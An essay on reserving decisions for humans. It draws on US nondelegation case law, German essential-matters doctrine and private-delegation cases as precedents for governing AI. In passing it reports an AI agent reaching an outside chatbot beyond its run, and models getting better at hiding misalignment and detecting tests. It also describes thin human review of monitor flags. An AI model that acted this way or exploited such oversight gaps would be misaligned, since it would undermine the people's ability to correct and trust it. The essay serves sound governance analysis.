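# Decisions Reserved for Humans: Nondelegation, Nuclear Command and Meaningful Human Control as Precedents for AI

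## What it means to reserve a decision for humans

Reserving a decision for humans means setting a rule in advance that only a person, or only the holder of a named office, may make it. The decisions covered by the rule form a reserved domain, and the person or body that keeps the power is the reserved decision-maker. Such rules predate computers. Constitutions give lawmaking to legislatures, and courts have long had to decide how much of that power a legislature may delegate. The governments of several nuclear states have said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over whether weapons that pick their own targets need "meaningful human control", which is human involvement that is more than nominal.

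People who build and regulate AI have also begun to reserve decisions for humans. *AllotNet* (2026) describes software that ranks households for humanitarian aid and queues their cases for staff, under the rule that "It may not reject anyone on its own." Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a much wider reservation, which they call the Non-Delegable Core. It covers government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance. They leave open whether machines would decide such cases well, and base the reservation on accountability, because somebody must bear responsibility for the decision and the public must be able to sanction, remove or overrule that person. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, argued in the 1970s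 that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A reservation based on accountability, unlike one based on the shortcomings of machines, does not weaken as machines improve.

### Lines by domain and lines by quantity

A limit on machine decisions can be set by domain ("no machine orders a nuclear launch") or by quantity ("machines make at most half of the decisions in this office"). Most of the published figures on AI inside the companies that develop it are about quantity. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects several. Anthropic rates its model Claude as "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise,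 correct and approve. Claude also writes more than 90% of the code that the company adds to its codebase. These figures measure AI's share of the work and don't limit it, but anyone who wanted to impose a cap would need numbers like them.

Suppose a hospital makes 100,000 decisions a year. Software makes 99,000 of them, such as booking appointments, reordering gloves, assigning cleaners and scheduling routine scans. Doctors and managers make the other 1,000, such as whether to end life support, detain a patient or close a ward. In a second hospital, staff make the 99,000 routine decisions and software makes the 1,000 grave ones. A 50% cap on machine decisions would forbid the first arrangement and permit the second, though almost anyone would rather be a patient in the first hospital. A domain line that reserves the 1,000 grave decisions for humans would permit the first arrangement and forbid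 the second.

It still misses something in the first one. Suppose the booking software gives slightly later slots to patients who live far away, because they miss more appointments. No single booking matters much, and none falls in the reserved domain. After five years, however, some of those patients have reached a surgeon too late, and others have never reached one. Doctors have decided every case that came to them, but the software has strongly influenced which cases came. Engin and colleagues treat this as a separate way for human authority to fail. Their main example is content moderation. Removing one post rarely meets any of their four criteria, but the pattern across millions of removals can narrow what the public can discuss. Because a person checking each decision would see nothing wrong, they call for an institution that continuously monitors all the decisions together and has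 the power to correct them.

A quantity measure would have shown the hospital how much of its routine had moved to software, but not which outcomes the routine favored. What counts as one decision also depends partly on bookkeeping, so a manager can lower the machine's share by logging staff decisions in smaller pieces. Averages hide the places where automation is already complete. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people may remain slightly involved in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of it. They therefore recommend that companies report automation by type of task and flag any such line. A percentage is also a very poor guide to who is in charge when AI produces a very large volume of output. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and by the Apollo estimate one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years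 of full-time reading to get through the output.

### Delegation, advice and execution

Reserving a decision for someone means that they may not delegate it, that is, give someone else the power to decide. They may still take advice, as long as they remain free to reject it, and they may have others carry out the decision once they have made it. For example, a minister who signs an order that civil servants recommended and leaves the police to enforce it has not delegated the decision.

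Ordinary AI users seem to draw similar distinctions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI agent should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. The study recommends agents that let users delegate the work while keeping checkpoints for approval.

In working organisations the categories overlap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who holds the information. A subordinate gains more of it when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent, even if nobody delegates anything. Carrying out a decision can also give someone power in this way. An order to "reduce the waiting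 list", for example, leaves most of the deciding to whoever carries it out.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, imagines a model that engineers have trained on a US president's speeches, orders and posts, and that screens memos and recommendations across the government. A president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. With the model, the president could have an "opinion" on every wetlands permit rule and rural broadband decision, and aides would occasionally check a small sample of these with the president. This is better described as delegation. Formally, each decision would still be the president's and the software would only execute it, but on most of these questions the president would never have made a decision for the software to execute.

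### The five steps of a decision

Cases like this are hard to classify because a decision is seldom a single act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered engineers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its four stages, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists them, are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The third stage contains two jobs that different people often do, drawing up the options and picking one. Separating them gives five steps, here with the closure of a hospital ward as the example:

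1. Gathering information: collecting figures on beds, staff and infections.
2. Sorting it: summarising and ranking the figures, and leaving some out.
3. Framing the options: proposing to close ward B or ward C, and not mentioning that the hospital could hire more nurses.
4. Choosing: the director signs for ward C.
5. Carrying out: staff move the patients.

Most reservations cover only the fourth step, the choice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for example, would confine AI to a support role in high-risk operations such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, and leave the final decision to humans. "Support" can include everything in the first three steps. The aid software's rule similarly bars the machine from rejecting cases but lets it rank them. A family at the bottom of a queue of thousands has not been rejected, and may still wait until the money runs out. Unlike most reservations,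 this system also keeps some human control earlier in the process, because staff set the weights in the ranking formula and can ask why a case is ranked where it is.

There are practical reasons to limit the reservation to the choice. A court or an auditor can find a signature or an order, whereas the sorting of information is continuous and spread across many people. No minister or general ever did the first three steps alone, so reserving all five would be unworkable even without computers. But the rule then depends on conditions it does not mention. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes, requirements for human oversight work only if the overseer has the information and powers they presuppose.

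### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers distinguish three levels of human involvement when a machine acts. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself and a person can intervene to stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, defines the first two in more detail. In the loop, the machine prepares an action and executes it only after a person explicitly approves that action. On the loop, a supervisor sets the limits within which the machine may act, monitors it, can veto or halt it, and audits samples. The framework sets the permitted level for each class of action, so one system can be under both arrangements at once.

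Writers use "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" differently. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, uses "on the loop" for oversight that keeps decisions AI-assisted rather than AI-driven, which others might call "in the loop". Pistillo and colleagues use "out of the loop" only when no human direction, execution, review or authorisation remains. A company could let AI agents approve all of its major decisions and still not meet that definition, so long as somebody reviewed a few of them afterwards.

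How much control a person on the loop has depends on the time and attention they can give. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run stopped two and a half hours after that. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Apollo calculates that those 50 amount to 0.0001% or less of the activity on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

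Engin and colleagues reject this type of supervision for the decisions in their core. They want a person present in the act of deciding, not just reviewing outputs afterwards. They also reject the argument that people have already decided by writing the rules the machine follows. In a hypothetical from Rozenshtein, a foreign military's AI probes the US power grid at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes, an American system has weighed its options and disrupted the other side's military networks, under an authorisation that officials granted in advance. An officer learns of it at 3:51 and the president at breakfast. For Engin and colleagues, the officials' general authorisation would not be enough, because decisions in the core cannot be adequately covered by general terms written beforehand. Yet a rule that put a person back in the loop might achieve little. Rozenshtein himself warns that such rules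 could end in rubber-stamping, with people approving proposals without judging them.

### Why the idea arises for advanced AI

Many safety rules forbid an event, such as a release of radiation or the sale of a weapon. One of the main worries about advanced AI is that people will gradually lose influence, which could happen without any such event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. Companies that replace people with AI gain economic power, and they have reason to use it to influence policy and public opinion so that the replacement can continue. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens. People could lose influence this way even if no AI system ever sought power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies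 this risk as one that no single agent causes and that has no single defining event.

A domain line lets a legislator forbid machines from making listed types of decision. The rule fits in one sentence, laypeople understand it, and an inspector can look for a human name on the document. It also counters the steady pressure to remove people from decisions. Once a company has automated most of a process, the remaining human steps hold up the rest, and Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The pressure grows as a system improves, because people become less able to second-guess it. Human review can also disappear when a system performs badly, as it did in the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare. Officials removed human review of the notices step by step, hundreds of thousands of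 the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which society gradually outsources its decisions to AI systems and people never challenge them. The objection has some force, since people do resist. But it doesn't undermine the case for reserved domains, because publishing their boundaries helps make such challenges possible.

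A line between reserved and delegated decisions is harder to check than to state. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo find it unclear which decisions AI companies commit to keeping in human hands. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing of November 2026 that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", without naming them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list, which might include large training runs, the deployment of a model inside or outside the company, and any weakening of the oversight of AI agents. Companies would also report each case in which an agent made a listed decision anyway. Because a signature does not prove that anybody exercised judgment, companies would also mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and count how many the human approvers reject, much as US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto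 screeners' X-ray feeds.

### Caputo's proposal: non-delegable decisions about AI

The governance of AI is itself something that might be reserved for humans, because officials and companies already use AI to help write the rules. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for a model in administrative law, the body of law that controls government agencies. Agencies know more than the legislature that created them and the courts that review them, and they may drift from their purpose because of internal pressures or capture by the interests they regulate. Caputo sees the same two problems, superior knowledge and possible misalignment, in advanced AI.

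Caputo draws two main lessons about limits. The first is about scope. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power, and Caputo would limit delegations to AI in a similar way. He suggests that some areas, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, "might be best marked out as non-delegable", and should be designed by humans or by AIs under significant human instruction and oversight. The second is about procedure. Courts that cannot judge the substance of a technical rule can still check whether the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems, and would have them take public comments into account. Under such conditions he is willing to delegate a good deal. For example, an AI could divide a company's budget for red-teaming (attacking one's own system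 to find its faults) if it explained the division and a human approved very large shifts.

His treatment of thresholds shows how little of a decision humans may keep when it is reserved for them. An AI could research and draft the threshold at which a company must run a comprehensive risk evaluation, and an accountable human might then accept or reject it. The human takes only the fourth step of the decision, after the AI has done the first three and framed the options as a yes or a no to its own draft. Someone without the expertise to write the threshold will often have no grounds for rejecting it.

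Much therefore depends on the reasons the AI gives. Caputo hopes that studying a model's internal workings (interpretability) and monitoring its written reasoning could give people more insight into AI decisions than they have ever had into those of human agencies. That may come true, but the Apollo paper reports that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when someone is testing them. Having a second AI vouch for the first would not satisfy Engin and colleagues either, because the longer chain of authority would still not end in a person. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, grants that administrative law is a poor fit for many problems of AI governance, and leaves it to later work to set decision rules for delegation.

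## The nondelegation doctrine and lawmaking power

The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that a legislature may not give away its power to make law. American judges derive it from the opening words of Article I of the US Constitution, which place "All legislative Powers herein granted" in Congress. This reserves federal lawmaking for two elected chambers, which must agree on a text before the president signs or vetoes it. Federal agencies nevertheless issue thousands of binding rules a year with Congress's authorisation. *Clarke on Justice Gorsuch Meeting the Moment* (Clarke, 2026) repeats the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's joke that the doctrine has had one good year and some two hundred bad ones. The Supreme Court has never disowned the doctrine, but 1935 is the only year in which it used the doctrine to stop Congress from giving lawmaking power to the president.

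### What Article I reserves, and why

The usual reasons for the rule concern accountability, deliberation and liberty. In *Article I, Section 1*, Eskridge and Rao explain the provision jointly and then debate it. Neomi Rao, a federal appeals judge, argues that laws get their legitimacy from the consent people give through their representatives. A large assembly also has to argue and compromise, which the framers expected to frustrate small factions. Requiring two chambers to agree makes laws harder to pass, so a government bound by that requirement will impose fewer rules than one whose agencies can issue them alone.

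Another argument is that the people delegated lawmaking to Congress as their agent, and that an agent cannot pass on a delegated power without the consent of whoever gave it. *Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025) traces this argument to John Locke.

None of these arguments depends on Congress deciding well. Justice Elena Kagan, who defends broad delegation, has written that members often know too little to regulate an issue sensibly, and are aware of it. An agency's greater expertise is a good reason to favor delegation, but it doesn't answer an argument about who should be responsible.

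William Eskridge, a law professor at Yale, doubts that the text reserves lawmaking to Congress so strictly. It might bar Congress from letting others make binding rules, or only from letting them pass statutes. Or it might make Congress the supreme lawmaker, so that others can make law only with its permission, which it can give as it sees fit.

Some early members of Congress wanted to reserve more to the legislature than courts now require. Justice Neil Gorsuch describes one episode in his concurrence in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case on President Trump's emergency tariffs. After a military defeat in 1791, the government needed money for a larger army, and a House resolution proposed asking the Treasury secretary, Alexander Hamilton, how to raise it. The House did ask him, but only after debating whether the Constitution allowed it to seek the executive's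 advice on revenue at all. The members who objected wanted the legislature to draw up even the options itself, but the doctrine that courts later developed does not restrict executive advice.

### From details to the intelligible principle

In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), the Supreme Court held that Congress could let federal courts set their own procedures for enforcing judgments. Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished important subjects, which the legislature must regulate entirely by itself, from matters of less interest, where it may pass a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He admitted that nobody had drawn the line exactly. Congress also passed laws whose effect depended on the president finding a fact. For example, an act of 1815 ended extra duties on a foreign country's shipping once the president was satisfied that the country had abolished its own. The Court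 did not strike down any federal statute for excessive delegation in the nineteenth century.

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). A tariff law let the president adjust duties to equalise the costs of producing a good at home and abroad. When President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, an importer sued. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that Congress may confer discretion if it lays down "an intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow, and that equalising costs was such a principle. Marshall had treated some subjects as too important for Congress to delegate, whatever instructions it gave, but Taft's test lets Congress delegate decisions on almost any subject if it provides guidance.

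Both provisions that failed the test in 1935 were part of the National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal law. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned the president's power to ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped beyond state quotas. Congress had not indicated when he should use this power, so the decision was left to him. *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned "codes of fair competition", which trade associations drafted for their own industries and the president approved. The Schechters, who ran a slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, had broken the poultry code. The Court found that "fair competition" had no settled meaning that could limit the president, although the codes reached across the economy.

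Since then the Court has accepted much vaguer instructions than the one Taft upheld, including directions to license broadcasters in the "public interest", to fix "fair and equitable" prices, and to set air-quality standards "requisite" to protect public health. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), courts now ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and the Supreme Court has applied this test flexibly. Weldemariam (2026), in *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective*, calls the standard "extraordinarily forgiving".

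### Scalia's question of degree

Justice Antonin Scalia gave the best-known explanation for this leniency in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). Congress had created a commission to write binding sentencing guidelines for federal judges, and the Court upheld it, with only Scalia dissenting. He agreed with the majority that the commission had enough guidance. No statute can be entirely precise, he reasoned, so the people who carry it out must make some judgments, including judgments of policy. The dispute is therefore over how much policy they may make, which is "a question of degree". Judges have no measure for the right amount, so they almost never feel qualified to overrule Congress.

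Scalia added that Congress has a reason to restrain itself, because each delegation strengthens a rival branch. Rao finds this too optimistic, because members of Congress may prefer to avoid responsibility for hard choices and can gain personal influence over the agencies that make those choices instead.

Scalia's reasoning rests on the fact that instructions, however detailed, leave some judgment to whoever follows them. It does not turn every domain line into a quantity line, because some reserved powers consist of an act that anyone can identify, and these stay categorical. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tax of half a percent is as unlawful as one of fifty percent. Indiana's constitution lets only the governor call an emergency session of the legislature. When a statute also gave that power to a legislative committee, the state's supreme court struck it down in *Holcomb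 v. Bray* (2022) without having to decide how much discretion was too much. A line drawn around a kind of judgment, such as "policy" or "consequential decisions", does turn into a question of degree.

Clear rules about who must perform an act also have a weakness, because someone else can decide the substance while the rule is formally followed. Revenue bills must originate in the House of Representatives. In 2009 the Senate took a bill that had originated in the House, about tax credits for home buyers in the armed forces, deleted its text, and wrote in what became the Affordable Care Act, including new taxes.

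Scalia dissented, objecting to the kind of power delegated. He argued that officials may make some law in the course of executing statutes or deciding cases, but that the sentencing commission did neither and only made law. No other justice joined him.

Justice Clarence Thomas draws another categorical line in his dissent in the Supreme Court's tariff case. He argues that only rules setting the conditions for taking someone's life, liberty or property are truly legislative, and that Congress may hand the president its other powers, including those to borrow money, raise armies and regulate foreign trade. He notes that the first Congress let President Washington borrow up to $12 million at his discretion. Gorsuch replies that Article I lists all these powers together without distinguishing among them, and that the House in the early 1790s refused, on nondelegation grounds, to let the president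 choose postal routes. Thomas's rule would spare judges from weighing how much discretion a law gives, but it would let Congress delegate most of the listed powers. People would also still argue over which category a power belongs to. Thomas, for example, treats importing goods as a privilege, while Gorsuch doubts that the patriots of the Boston Tea Party saw duties on tea as a royal prerogative.

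Scalia's "degree" also differs from the quantity that a cap on machine decisions limits. A hospital can count how many of its decisions software makes, but there is no unit for measuring how much policy Congress leaves to an agency when it asks for rules in the "public interest". A line between domains that becomes a question of degree is therefore harder to enforce than a percentage.

### Gorsuch's test, and the Court's answer

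In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Gorsuch argued in dissent for replacing the intelligible principle test with something stricter. The case concerned a 2006 statute that required sex offenders to register and let the attorney general specify how far this applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the statute five to three. Kagan, writing for four justices, read it as requiring the attorney general to register all of these earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left little discretion. Gorsuch read the same words as letting the attorney general register all, some or none of them.

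Gorsuch's dissent would allow Congress to set the policy and let others fill up the details, to make a rule's application depend on facts that the executive finds, and to give the other branches duties that are not legislative or that overlap with powers they already hold. A judge would ask whether the statute sets out the facts the executive must consider and the criteria for judging them, and above all whether Congress made the policy judgments itself. According to Clarke, this view briefly looked as if it might win. Chief Justice John Roberts and Thomas had joined the dissent, Justice Samuel Alito had voted to uphold the statute but wanted to revisit the test, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh had taken no part.

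The fact-finding part of the test would give judges something firm to check, but they would have no firm way to apply the part about details, because a large enough detail is a policy and nobody has said where a detail becomes one. Kagan objected that if this delegation was unconstitutional, most of the government was too.

The Court could have adopted the stricter view in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had set no rate or numerical limit. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that the payments were a tax, and that Congress cannot delegate a taxing power without such a limit. Kagan, now writing for six justices including Roberts and Kavanaugh, upheld the scheme under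 the existing test. The Court also found that the private company administering the fund only advised the FCC. HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test, Is Constitutional* (2025) quotes the central finding, that the statute contains "determinate standards". For example, the FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the programme, which Kagan read as both a floor and a ceiling.

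Kagan also explained why requiring a numerical limit would be a poor test. It would reject even tight limits if they were expressed in words, and accept even loose numerical ones, such as a tax cap set at an enormous sum.

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that the scheme failed even the existing test. The FCC has considerable control over what the programme covers, so a limit of whatever is "sufficient" for the programme restrains the agency much less than it appears to. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* notes that he still expressed "some optimism", because the Court had not ruled on two provisions that let the FCC support additional and more advanced services. SCOTUSblog reports that Kavanaugh left open whether he would accept the same delegation to an agency independent of the president.

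The opinions were closer on method than the vote suggests. An analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that all three main opinions require more guidance from Congress for larger powers. Kagan wrote that Congress must give more guidance where an agency's action will affect the entire national economy. Gorsuch demanded "more significant limits" for a more significant power. Both sides thus treat the question as one of degree, but they disagree about how much discretion is acceptable for a given power.

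### Major questions: an indirect way to enforce the line

The Court has also protected Congress's power without striking down any statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an official who claims a power of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Court used this doctrine to block a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers, which the government had based on a law about "safe and healthful working conditions". In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) it rejected the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. In both cases the Court found that Congress had not delegated the power clearly enough, and did not consider whether Congress could have delegated it.

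The Supreme Court's tariff case shows how divided the justices are about the major questions doctrine. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all trading partners, and raised the total on most Chinese goods to 145%. On 20 February 2026 six justices held that the act does not authorise tariffs. Roberts noted that Congress has always delegated tariff power explicitly and with limits, such as a ceiling of 15% for 150 days. Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined him in relying on the doctrine. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Kagan objected that in earlier cases the Court had used the doctrine to cancel delegations that Congress had approved.

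No justice held the statute an unconstitutional delegation, but several wrote about the doctrine. Gorsuch described the intelligible principle test as "relatively lax" and argued that the president's reading of the statute would fail even that test. Kavanaugh, in dissent, wrote that the Court has never applied the strict limits on delegation in foreign affairs, including tariffs, where Congress has given presidents broad discretion since the founding. Gorsuch would relax the limits only where the president has constitutional powers of his own, and the government had conceded that the president has none over tariffs in peacetime.

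Gorsuch's main argument for the major questions doctrine is that a lost power is hard to recover. An employer can immediately withdraw authority from an agent who oversteps, but if a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, Congress usually needs his signature, or enough votes to override his veto, to take it back. Kavanaugh replied that Congress can refuse money until the president accepts limits, and that it has sometimes narrowed broad grants, as it did with foreign surveillance in 1978. He is right that Congress can do this, but it takes a determined majority, and the president keeps the power in the meantime.

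Gorsuch also argues that the rule has a long history. He cites a 1786 English case about the Company of Cutlers, which had broad authority from Parliament to regulate its members and had searched a workshop and seized badly made forks. The court held that Parliament had to grant such an extraordinary power expressly. Barrett accepts such cases as evidence of how people read grants of authority, but not as permission for judges to choose a worse reading of a statute to protect Congress. She asks why judges should make it harder for Congress to delegate a power when the Constitution allows it to.

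Her question points to a gap in the doctrine, which restrains only officials who take a power that Congress never clearly gave them. If Congress explicitly hands over a major decision, the only limit is the intelligible principle requirement, which blocks almost nothing. Eskridge still thinks rules like the doctrine are probably the best balance available, because strictly enforcing nondelegation would make governing much harder, but he concedes that judges may apply them unevenly. Gorsuch makes a similar charge in the tariff case, listing four earlier cases in which the liberal justices read broad statutory language much more generously.

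### Courts that enforce the rule more firmly

Many US states still enforce the nondelegation doctrine. Weldemariam describes two ideas of lawmaking, in which federal courts ask whether Congress authorised something, while stricter state courts ask whether the legislature itself made the basic choices. Massachusetts judges examine whether the legislature has delegated a fundamental policy decision, whether it has given adequate guidance, and whether safeguards limit officials' discretion. Mississippi and Pennsylvania treat defining crimes and imposing taxes as tasks for the legislature. In the *Boreali v. Axelrod* line of cases, New York's highest court has rejected sweeping health rules because an agency had settled a political dispute that the legislature had declined to settle.

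In 2004, the Florida Supreme Court struck down a law that let the governor order doctors to resume feeding Terri Schiavo, a woman in a persistent vegetative state, after courts had allowed them to stop. It did so partly because the law gave him no standards for deciding when to use the power or when to lift his order. In 2020, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law on the governor's emergency powers. It found that the words "reasonable" and "necessary" did not limit the governor enough, though a federal court would very likely have accepted them.

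Germany's Federal Constitutional Court goes further in defining which decisions parliament must make itself. Its doctrine of essential matters (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*) reserves all essential decisions for parliament, above all those affecting the exercise of fundamental rights. Article 80 of the German constitution adds that a law allowing the government to issue regulations must specify their content, purpose and scope. In 2003 the court held that school authorities could not refuse to employ a teacher because of her headscarf unless the state's parliament had passed a law on the matter. In its 2021 climate ruling, the court objected that the legislature had given the government too little direction on how to set emission limits for the years after 2030. The legislature had to set the amounts itself or specify more closely how the government should do so.

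The German court doesn't always require parliament to legislate in detail. In 1978 it reviewed the law behind a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar and found that parliament had made the essential decision to permit nuclear power. It accepted an open-ended safety standard because a fixed one would have fallen behind the technology.

"Essential" is as much a matter of degree as "intelligible", and German critics have long complained that it means whatever the court considers essential, but the court still enforces it. This counts against the last step of Scalia's argument, because judges can apply rules that are questions of degree, as they do with reasonable care or proportionate punishment. Enforcement is probably less disruptive in Germany, though, because a German government normally commands a majority in parliament and can pass the missing law within months. In the United States, Congress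 may take decades to replace a statute that the Supreme Court strikes down.

### Can a machine's objective supply the guidance?

Software that makes decisions for an agency also raises the question of whether instructions can make a delegation lawful. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that existing law allows agencies to use machine learning. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. A tax agency, for example, might have software choose the audits that would recover the most unpaid tax. People must choose that objective and state it precisely before the system can run. Coglianese and Lehr reason that since courts accept "public interest" as sufficient guidance for human officials, an exact formula should easily meet the same standard.

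The argument is a sound reading of the federal test, but it proves less than it seems to. Congress must supply the guidance that the Constitution requires. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot fix an unlawfully vague statute by adopting limits of its own. An objective that the agency writes therefore cannot replace guidance missing from the statute. If the statute does provide enough guidance, the objective may show that people at the agency still direct the work.

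A precise formula can also leave policy questions unsettled. Software that recovers the most tax per audit may concentrate on poor households, whose returns are simple to check, and its formula doesn't address whether that is acceptable. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that such choices are often hidden in a system's design, and that agencies that buy the system unknowingly leave them to the vendor. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that legislatures delegate to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to particular cases, and that an agency gives up these qualities when it relies on tools it doesn't understand.

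The technology has also changed since Coglianese and Lehr wrote. The company that builds a large language model chooses its training objectives, which concern predicting text and producing answers that people or other models rate highly. An agency that uses the model directs it mostly through written instructions, which may be no more exact than "fair and equitable". Instructions that vague leave the model the same room for judgment that Congress's guidance leaves an agency. Caputo's proposal that delegations to AI should carry an intelligible principle would therefore add little protection if courts applied that requirement as leniently as they have since 1935. A stricter version could follow the German court and require people to settle the essential questions, such as whom an audit system may burden and how many wrongful audits are tolerable, before the software decides anything.

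## Approving the work of private bodies and contractors

Officials often approve documents that someone else wrote, such as a consultant's bus timetable or a court order that the winning side's lawyers drafted. American law has two bodies of rules on how much the official must do for such a decision to remain the government's. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private actors may perform governmental tasks only if a public agency supervises them. Federal contracting rules list work that companies may not do for the government at all. Judges and procurement officials developed both with human advisers in mind, but an official can just as easily approve an AI system's draft without judging it.

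### The coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise the soft-coal industry, where companies had been undercutting each other and reducing wages. Under the new law, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agreed on maximum working hours, those limits bound every company that had joined the industry's code. Wage agreements worked similarly within each district. Joining was formally voluntary, but every company owed a tax of 15% on its sales, and members got most of it back.

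The Supreme Court struck down these provisions in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), calling them "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court reasoned that public officials are presumably disinterested, while large coal companies may have interests opposed to those of the small companies they were regulating. The ruling relied on the Fifth Amendment's due process clause, which protects people from arbitrary loss of liberty or property. The scheme was flawed both because no official had to agree to the hours or wages and because the people who set them stood to gain from them.

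Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new act, regional boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could "approve, disapprove, or modify" them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld this arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance". Producers with a stake in the prices still proposed them, and they knew far more about coal than the commissioners did. The Court considered the commission's statutory powers, but not whether the commissioners were able to use them well.

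Having the last word doesn't always make someone the decision-maker, however. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court considered a law that let the agriculture secretary require tobacco inspection at an auction market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favor. The growers could block the scheme, but the Court held that Congress had made the law and had merely attached a condition to it. The growers could not rewrite the inspection rules, whereas the coal commission could rewrite the prices. The commission was therefore the decision-maker because it could change the content of the decision as well as approve or reject it.

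### How a private company helps to set a federal charge

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Consumers' Research*, the 2025 case on the telecoms subsidy fund. The FCC runs the fund through a private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC). The two set the charge on telecoms carriers every quarter, as follows:

1. Carriers report to USAC the revenue that they expect from interstate and international services.
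2. USAC adds up these figures, estimates what the subsidies and its own administration will cost, and sends the totals to the FCC.
3. The FCC divides the projected cost by the projected revenue to get a percentage, the "contribution factor", and publishes it.
4. The FCC has 14 days to change the projections. Under its own rules, they count as approved if it does nothing.
5. USAC bills each carrier.

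If the programmes need $2 billion and carriers expect $8 billion in revenue, for example, each carrier pays a quarter of its expected revenue. The official percentage, which the FCC calculates on a slightly smaller base, was above 36% in the first half of 2025.

Kagan, writing for the majority, found USAC "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget, issues directives it must follow, and can review its work from scratch. She also noted that USAC makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic". Forecasting how much schools and hospitals will claim takes some judgment, but the FCC decides who may claim and for what.

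The challengers replied that the FCC had no real control because it rubber-stamped USAC's figures. The Court answered that it is enough for a private party's recommendations to require the agency's approval before they take effect, "regardless of how freely given", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. An agency can therefore satisfy this part of the doctrine even if it approves every proposal without studying it. The FCC's 14-day rule weakens the standard further, because the agency can approve a figure by publishing it and then staying silent.

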